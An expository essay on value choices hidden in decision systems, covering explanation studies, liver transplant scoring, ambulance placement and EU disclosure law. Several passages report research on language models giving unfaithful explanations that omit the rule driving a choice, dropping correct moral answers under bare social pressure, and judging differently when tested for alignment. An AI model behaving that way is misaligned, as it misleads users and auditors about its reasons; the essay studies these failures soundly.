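All participants saw the situation, the options, who would decide and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw only this, another also saw how much each feature had contributed to the score, and a third saw possible good and bad consequences of both options. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the robot's ability and morality, and how far they agreed with its allocations. The software recorded how often they let its allocations stand. The score for "meaningful human control" was the lowest of five measures: experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate interventions and felt responsibility.

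| Measure | Effect size, kind of explanation | Effect size, robot's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Moral trust | 0.19 | **0.36** |
| Stated agreement | 0.08 | **0.33** |
| Allocations left to stand | **0.34** | **0.63** |
| Meaningful human control | 0.21 | **0.26** |

Bold marks the statistically significant effects. Those for autonomy all favoured the less autonomous robot. No combination of explanation and autonomy had a significant effect of its own. (One of those effect sizes appears as 1.71, which must be a misprint, since its p-value was 0.41.)

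According to the abstract, people disagreed more when the robots explained potential consequences. These participants did overrule the robot more often than either of the other groups, but their stated agreement was about the same. The evidence is weaker for the abstract's claim that they also took on greater moral responsibility. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen consequences cited control and responsibility five times as a reason for taking decisions back, and those who had seen feature contributions did so four times.

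The extra interventions seem to have been selective. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took back more decisions as the sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups showed no such trend. The experiment can't show whether these interventions led to better decisions. The kind of explanation made no difference to the share of victims rescued, but most participants rescued everyone anyway.

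The list of consequences, which changed people's behaviour most, also wasn't strictly an explanation of the robot's allocation. The robot used its formula to determine who should decide, and the formula didn't include the consequences, which the researchers had written by hand before the study. The chart of feature contributions did describe the calculation, but it had no detectable effect on how often people intervened.

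People may accept a machine's moral role for reasons unrelated to its explanations. In an experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI that either checked moral compliance or made moral decisions. Preference for the AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In the checking group, 35% of participants mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the deciding group. An AI's lack of ulterior motives is less reassuring if its verdicts depend on settings that people chose, because those people can have such motives.

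### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Anyone can read the rule in the surgery's booking program. A language model has no such rule to read, so researchers test whether its stated reasons fit its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that an accurate explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They used five other models as observers. Each observer saw a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicted the second answer with and without the model's explanation. The score is

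(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has provided 9 of the 30 missing percentage points and scores 30%.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with scores ranging from 11% to 37%. These explanations also helped more than ones that other models wrote for the same answers. But in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly when given the explanation. These figures cover seven datasets, only one of which concerns moral dilemmas.

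One moral case shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Both choices fit a rule of saving women, which was missing from the explanation. The researchers collected only one answer per question, so some inconsistency could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

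*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) examined model rationales that sound like expected utility theory. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspection deducted up to 60 points. Almost all the models' rationales were classified as appeals to expected value, partly because the prompts supplied the numbers and the coding rules gave that label priority.

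Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspections by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that were not already inspecting nearly every time. Tafveez takes this as a mismatch with the stated reasoning, but a short calculation makes the mismatch less clear. Suppose a problem with probability *p* would certainly cause a failure, and inspection at cost *c* would reveal it in time to cancel.

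Value of skipping = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 150 × *p*

Value of inspecting = 100 × (1 − *p*) − *c*

Inspection is worthwhile if *c* is less than 150 × *p*, which is 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 at 70%. Probability should therefore matter a lot for serious problems. For trivial problems, inspection isn't worthwhile at any probability. The results average over both kinds of problem, so even a perfect maximiser of expected value might show only a modest effect of probability.

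Tafveez's other test is more informative. It changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Replacing scattered background records with a named report that might exist reversed 48% to 80% of the selected decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new rationales mentioned this feature. When the probability was raised, Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned it but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Omitting a consideration that changed the decision is a more serious fault than mentioning one that didn't, since a rationale can accurately mention considerations that were too weak to change the outcome.

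### Reasons that follow the answer

Sometimes the irrelevant influence affects the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, moral questions with two possible answers. They then told the models, without giving any argument, that experts or most people favoured one answer. When this claim was strongly worded, the models abandoned 37.1% of their correct answers and corrected 36.8% of their wrong ones, as judged by the benchmark. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones.

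Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot distinguish good pressure from bad on moral questions. However, the models initially got only 50.3% of these questions right, which is no better than guessing. If their answers were unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the two rates would be nearly equal however the models responded to pressure. This objection does not affect the finding that a bare endorsement reversed more than a third of the answers.

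Asking the models to reason first made them more compliant, and both rates rose to about 51%. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 cases of reasoning in which a model had given in to a misleading claim on a moral question. In 81.6% of them, the claim had affected the reasoning itself, so the text contained no correct conclusion that the model later dropped. Someone who read only the reasoning might find that it supported the answer well.

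*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that, for everyday dilemmas from Reddit, irrelevant text changed some verdicts but did not significantly change the moral language of the responses.

Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. *MoReBench* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted contrary reasoning into the thinking of three open-weight models, and this could change the models' final moral choices. The two findings are compatible, since an irrelevant cue may help produce the reasoning, which then helps produce the answer. In that case, an explanation that repeats the reasoning is accurate but incomplete, because it omits the cue.

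The kind of reason a model gives also depends on when it is asked. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley problems. The models' reasons leaned towards duties and rules when written before the decision and towards consequences when written after it. Labelling the reasons involves some judgment. "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological, but a consequentialist who gives extra weight to the worst-off could say the same. Even so, a patient who received only the later reasons might think the model gave more weight to outcomes than its earlier reasoning suggests.

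### Are the implied trade-offs stable?

Another approach is to ignore a model's stated reasons and infer its utilities from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with 500 possible outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently and more like an agent with a well-defined utility function. If such a function were stable, people could inspect it much as they inspect the weights in a hand-written system.

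Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how stable models' choices were when the surrounding task changed. Models had to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama models, with 50 outcomes that included deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and the rescue of animals. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each context, making 122,500 choices in total. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that the more often a model preferred one outcome to another, the further apart their utilities were.

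The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes did change. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. That model ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

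A factor of 2.47 can easily change a decision. In the library example, the system stopped recommending the book once discovery was 4.8 times as bad as passing was good. If a model's exchange rate were 3 in one context and 7.4 in another, it would recommend the book in the first context but not the second.

These ratios depend on where zero is, which is a design choice. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, a ratio of 3. If a different context makes "no change" more attractive by 0.5, the utilities become 2.5 and 0.5 and the ratio rises to 5, although the difference between them is still 2. Some of the instability may therefore come from the reference point. Changes in rank don't depend on where zero is, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

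Being tested may also count as a context. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models judged whether to launch a war. The researchers varied the chance of success, civilian deaths and three other factors, and collected 12,800 judgments under two prompts. If the weight a model gives to civilian deaths depends on whether it is being tested, an auditor can't measure that weight once and publish the result.

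### Where people make the choices

Developers' choices influence the exchange rate in these models, even though no one entered it directly. They first select the text a model learns from. Trhlik and colleagues point out that this text comes from groups with very different values, and suggest that different contexts bring out different values. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after the later stages of training, so they can't say which stage is responsible. Kim and Flanigan suggest that moral training data largely reflects what people agree on. If so, a claim that most people favour an answer may resemble the evidence the model learned from.

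In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers also choose the raters and write their instructions. Some developers write principles and have a model judge answers by them, a method Anthropic called "constitutional AI" in 2022. A principle such as "prefer the less harmful answer" doesn't specify what counts as harm or how to compare one harm with another.

These judgments then have to become a reward, a number that training tries to increase. A common method also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose that two answers to a dilemma were equally likely before training, and that 60% of raters prefer the first. In the standard version of this method, if training works perfectly, the odds of the model giving the first answer become

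(60/40)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and it gives that answer 98% of the time. A technical setting thus determines whether the minority's view survives, in addition to the choice of whose preferences to aggregate. A user who asks the model for its reasons will probably hear an argument for the first answer and nothing about β.

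### An accurate report of arbitrary weights

With most models, nobody knows the true weights, so a model's account of them is hard to check. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoided this problem by choosing the weights themselves. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and other features. The training examples showed which product each character would choose but never mentioned the weights. The researchers later estimated the weights from the model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them.

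| Stage of training | Correlation of weights in choices with true weights | Correlation of reported weights with weights in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model made good choices but explained them poorly. Its explanations became much more accurate with further training, although the researchers never trained it to describe its weights. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but did not develop accurate reports when the researchers trained all their layers. A model can therefore make good decisions without being able to explain them accurately.

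People are not much better at this. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about who should receive a kidney. Most participants liked the idea of weighting different factors, but when asked about the weights, they could only say which factors mattered more, not by how much.

Choosing between washing machines is far from a moral dilemma, but the example separates accuracy from justification unusually clearly. At the later stage, the model could report fairly accurately how much a character cared about noise. But the researchers had generated the weights at random, so there was no reason to justify them.

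## Procedures in use and what their designers must disclose

Those random weights harmed nobody because the characters were fictional. Public services that rank real people have to defend their weights, and the United Kingdom's scheme for offering donated livers is a well-documented case. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced it in 2018. For each liver, a program predicts how much longer each suitable patient would live with a transplant than without one, and NHSBT offers the liver first to the patient with the biggest difference.

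### How the liver score works

In 2013, NHSBT asked a working group to find the rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined it. A rule based on need would favour the patients likely to die soonest, and one based on utility would favour those likely to live longest with the new liver. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations that compared both with a rule based on benefit, which combines them. The benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life among patients as a whole. The group recommended it in 2014. The resulting formula is simple to state:

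Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 patient characteristics and 6 donor characteristics used in the two predictions, including the patient's age, blood test results and number of tumours. NHSBT calculates the score to five decimal places. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number comes first, which is arbitrary but publicly disclosed in the policy.

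The score isn't used to allocate every liver. Emergency patients come first. When an adult donor's liver reaches the ordinary waiting lists, a random draw sends it to the main list with 90% probability and, with 10% probability, to a separate list for people with less typical reasons for needing a transplant, such as unbearable itching, where the patient who has waited longest has priority. NHSBT based the 10% on the share of new patients who join that list. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to individual transplant centres, whose doctors choose the patient.

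### What a five-year horizon leaves out

The two predictions cover only five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says that the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS). It argues that the five-year limit leads the scheme to underestimate the benefit to younger people. According to NHS England, between 71% and 85% of liver recipients are still alive after five years, depending on their disease. Most recipients therefore outlive the period that the score covers, and their later years do not count towards it.

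An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 65 are waiting for the same liver. If a patient's death rate is a constant λ per year, the expected number of years lived within a horizon of H years is

(1 − e^(−λH))/λ

Without a transplant, let λ be 0.4 for the woman and 1 for the man, which means they would live for 2.5 years and 1 year on average. With a transplant, let it be 0.04 for her and 0.06 for him. Their chances of being alive after five years are then 82% and 74%, both within NHS England's range. Over five years, their scores are

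Woman: 4.53 − 2.16 = 2.37 years

Man: 4.32 − 0.99 = 3.33 years

so the man gets the first offer. The order depends on the horizon.

| Horizon | Woman's benefit (years) | Man's benefit (years) | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.4 | 3.3 | Man |
| 10 years | 5.8 | 6.5 | Man |
| 20 years | 11.3 | 10.6 | Woman |
| No limit | 22.5 | 15.7 | Woman |

Under the five-year rule, the woman would rank below the man even if the transplant were certain to keep her alive for all five years, because her score could not exceed 5 − 2.16, or 2.84 years. Doubling the horizon doesn't change the order. She ranks above him only when the horizon is longer than about 15 years, though a shorter one would be enough if the example let the man's death rate rise with age.

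The real score has a similar pattern. PSC Support quotes a modelling study that applied it to data on 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. The median score was 1,317 days for people aged 60 or over and 706 days for people aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was about equally severe on standard measures. With a transplant, the median predicted survival within the five years was 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Without one, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Almost the whole gap in scores therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though they were not ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill before they scored that high.

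If the predictions are right, there is a case for this order, because a man who will probably die within a year cannot wait, whereas a woman who will probably live for more than two may get a later liver. But the formula doesn't include that consideration. It compares a transplant now with no transplant, when the real alternative for many patients is a later transplant. Biases in the waiting-list data could also make the predictions wrong.

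### Cancer and a registration year

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) reports that adding liver cancer to simulated patients lowered their chance of being offered a transplant, because the formula predicted that the cancer would help them survive without one.

One possible reason is that patients with cancer often join the list while their livers still work fairly well. In American registry data, *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that patients without cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant because their livers worked less well. That makes it reasonable for cancer patients to score lower on average, but it doesn't justify giving a patient with a tumour a lower score than one with the same blood test results and no tumour.

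This was a factual error in the model, so people with different views about fairness could agree that it needed fixing. PSC Support understands that NHSBT adjusted the formula to help cancer patients, and asked whether the change had worked.

Other adjustments were more technical. The models include the year in which a patient joined the list, so the designers must choose a baseline year. When statisticians updated the estimates, they got unexpected results and investigated this choice. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that the committee responsible for liver transplants then replaced the earliest year with the most recent group of years, 2013 to 2016, as the baseline. No theory of medical benefit says which year to choose. Of the choices in the liver scheme, this one is most like the order of the random draws in the rescue program, although there is a reason to prefer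 recent years if survival has changed.

NHSBT updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. The 2025 policy still lists hospital status among its characteristics without mentioning this change, so a patient who read the list could easily think that a hospital stay affected her priority.

### Why publishing the score did not end the dispute

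A BMJ blog post argues that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they force people to state their values and how much weight each should have. This was only half true of the liver scheme. Researchers could run the score on simulated patients, so the formula was available to specialists. But the 2025 policy doesn't give the weights or mention the five-year horizon, and the patient organisations said the weights were unclear.

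That access still gave critics better grounds for objecting. With a complete trace of the calculation, they could show that age and cancer affected the score in ways patients would not have guessed, and could link those effects to particular predictions.

Agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, and that NHSBT defended its "tough choices" as a way to save as many lives as possible. PSC Support accepts that fewer people have died on the waiting list under the scheme. However, NHSBT also promised, on its page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, more life-years from the livers transplanted. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years can favour different people, as in the case of the rescue team that could save one young person or three older ones. A score that ignores everything after the fifth year is a poor measure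 of life-years, so part of the criticism is that the scheme falls short of one of its own aims.

The score's aim is also in dispute. The patient organisations want the score to include quality of life, because some people on the list say they are existing rather than living. Improving the survival predictions would not meet this demand.

An individual patient could do little about any of this. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues discuss the case of Sarah Meredith, which the *Financial Times* had reported. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no right to appeal it. The UK does have an appeals panel for liver transplants (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*), but it hears cases about who can join the waiting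 list, not about priority on it.

A formal review of the scheme proposed to change this. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), which responds to a draft of the review, the main recommendations were:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors included
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a calculator that lets patients and doctors work out a score
- a right to appeal against a patient's priority

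The first recommendation bases the score on need instead of benefit. Designers could have kept the benefit rule and lengthened the horizon, but with a long enough horizon the rule would favour the young, and older patients might reasonably complain. A score based on need does not count future years. If it also left out age, the two patients in the example would rank equally whenever their livers were equally diseased, although the man's age may make him more likely to die soon.

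Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the critical papers on age and cancer. Around the same time, NHSBT was still working out what effect the recommendations would have. Patients may have to wait, since PSC Support noted that earlier agreed changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

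As Peterson and Broersen would expect, the explanation for the five-year horizon had to come from people, who remembered that there had been no data beyond five years. The lack of data was also a fair justification at the start, but it became a weaker one as data accumulated, even though it still explained the original choice.

### Ambulances, response times and survivors

How an ambulance service measures success can determine where its vehicles wait. Many services aim to reach a certain share of urgent calls within a fixed time, such as eight minutes. Under an eight-minute target, arriving after nine minutes counts the same as arriving after thirty.

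Erhan Erkut, Armann Ingolfsson and Güneş Erdoğan (2008), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, propose placing ambulances to maximise the expected number of survivors instead, and use data from Edmonton in Canada to compare the approaches. They conclude that the usual models don't distinguish well enough between the consequences of different response times. One survival curve they use comes from cardiac arrests in Ontario. It gives the chance of survival after a response time of *t* minutes as

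1/(1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262*t*))

Suppose that two towns of equal size are 12 minutes apart, and a service with one ambulance can station it halfway between them or two minutes from the first town. (The towns are invented, but the chances follow from the curve.)

| Station | Calls reached within 8 minutes | Survival, first town | Survival, second town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
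| Near the first town | 50% | 23.1% | 3.6% | 13.3% |

The ambulance goes halfway between the towns if the goal is to meet the eight-minute target, and near the first town if the goal is to maximize expected survival. Placing it near the first town saves about 40% more people. The chance of survival falls steeply in the first few minutes, so moving the ambulance very close to the first town saves more people there than it loses in the second. But people in the second town would have little reason to welcome the better average. A target that looks like a crude stand-in for survival may also protect them, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the target were ten minutes, both sites would meet it for every call, so it would give no reason to choose one over the other.

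The measures don't always conflict. Laura McLay and Maria Mayorga (2010), in *Evaluating Emergency Medical Service Performance Measures*, compared targets using data from Hanover County in Virginia. Placing ambulances to meet a seven- or eight-minute target also maximised survival there. Nine- and ten-minute targets led to more equal outcomes and better survival in rural areas. Moving the target from eight minutes to nine in that county therefore changed who was likely to survive, though a manager might see it as a small relaxation of the standard.

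The measure also affects which ambulance to send. Damitha Bandara, Mayorga and McLay (2012), in *Optimal Dispatching Strategies for Emergency Medical Systems to Increase Patient Survivability*, found that sending the closest ambulance was not always best for survival. That ambulance may be the only one near the next cardiac arrest, so a less urgent caller can sometimes wait for one farther away.

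### What the EU's AI Act requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some developers to record choices like these. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise emergency calls. Thoma's rescue centre would be an obvious candidate. The Act doesn't govern NHSBT's scheme because the UK is outside the EU, but the liver score is still a useful test of what the rules would make developers disclose.

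Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider (usually the developer) must prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. For a liver score, this should cover the decision to maximise survival benefit, the five-year horizon and the reason for it.

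Annex IV also mentions trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements, which concern matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A trade-off between younger and older patients isn't obviously one of these, though the provider might still have to describe it as a design choice.

Providing a "rationale" means giving the designers' reasons. "We had only five years of data" would qualify, and so would "the engineer thought 0.1 seemed reasonable", although a regulator might then ask further questions. Babic and colleagues think the provider should have to show that the choice was morally acceptable, but Annex IV doesn't require this.

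The documentation could miss two kinds of choice. The first is any choice that the designers didn't notice, such as a default threshold or the order of two random draws. The second is any choice in a program that doesn't count as AI. Under Recital 12 of the Act, the definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. A hand-written rescue program might therefore fall outside the Act, while a program with the same ethical settings but a success rate learned from data fell inside it. This distinction fits the problem poorly, because hand-written rules can hide value judgments too.

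The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including those for emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

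### What an affected person can find out

A provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years but has no general duty to publish it. For most systems on the Annex III list, the public can read an entry in an EU database, which includes a short description of the system's inputs and how it operates.

Article 86 gives individuals the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from a system on the Annex III list. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

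This right applies against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the developer. A local authority that bought its rescue software would have the developer's instructions, but not necessarily the reasons for the cut-off. This gap is smaller if one body both designs and runs the system, as NHSBT does. Article 86 also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. If the heart-scan software from earlier were high-risk only as a medical device, its documentation would have to include the brightness threshold, but Article 86 would not entitle the patient to an explanation of the diagnosis.

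The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

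The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. National law could not simply exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

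In the terms used for Ann and Ben, the Court rejected a bare trace and asked for something closer to the general rule. The woman waiting for a liver could learn a lot from being told how different data would have changed her result. For example, she might learn that the same blood tests would have put her higher on the list if she had been 65.

But it would probably not mention the five-year horizon. That limit is the same for every patient, so it isn't part of anyone's personal data, and changing her data wouldn't reveal it. She could argue that it is one of the "principles actually applied", and she might well win, but the judgment concerned a credit score and didn't settle how far such principles extend. The table compares what the different rules would provide if EU law covered the liver score.

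| Question | Regulator, under Annex IV | Patient, under Article 86 or C-203/22 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the score maximise? | Must be documented | Probably part of the explanation |
| How much does age matter? | Relevance of the parameters | Likely, especially through "what if" examples |
| Why does it stop at five years? | Design choice and rationale | No express right to the designers' reasons |
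| Is five years morally acceptable? | No express duty to show this | No express right to an argument |

Regulators would therefore be much better placed than patients to discover value-laden choices. Young patients have the strongest motive to question the time horizon, but they are the least likely to hear of it. A short public statement of what a system maximises, over what period and for whom would fill much of this gap. It would reveal few trade secrets, and it is hard to see any objection to it for a public service like NHSBT.

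### A welfare model in Rotterdam

In some cases, disclosure is useful only if it extends beyond the model. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a machine learning model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for possible fraud. The model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, although it never officially left the pilot stage. The city abandoned it in 2021. Two years later, journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and training data and found that the model performed poorly and disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups.

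Buszydlik and colleagues think this bias probably came from the training data. Officials had used their own judgment to select many of the people they investigated, so some groups may have been over-represented in that data. An explanation of one recipient's score might accurately list the features that raised it, such as her age or household, but she wouldn't learn from it that the officials' earlier suspicions had helped determine how much those features counted.

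The researchers identified five types of hazard in the whole arrangement of officials, rules and software, and considered how far explanation techniques could have reduced each one. They concluded that these techniques could reduce only a small part of the risk, and that several major hazards would have remained even with a model simple enough for people to read. They reasoned from public documents about what could have gone wrong, and did not test explanations on real recipients. But their conclusion is consistent with the liver scheme, where access to the formula helped critics find the problems but did not give anyone the power to correct them.

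Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. But the city's own Court of Audit had found in 2021 that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system. A recipient who asked why the model worked as it did might therefore have found nobody who could explain it.
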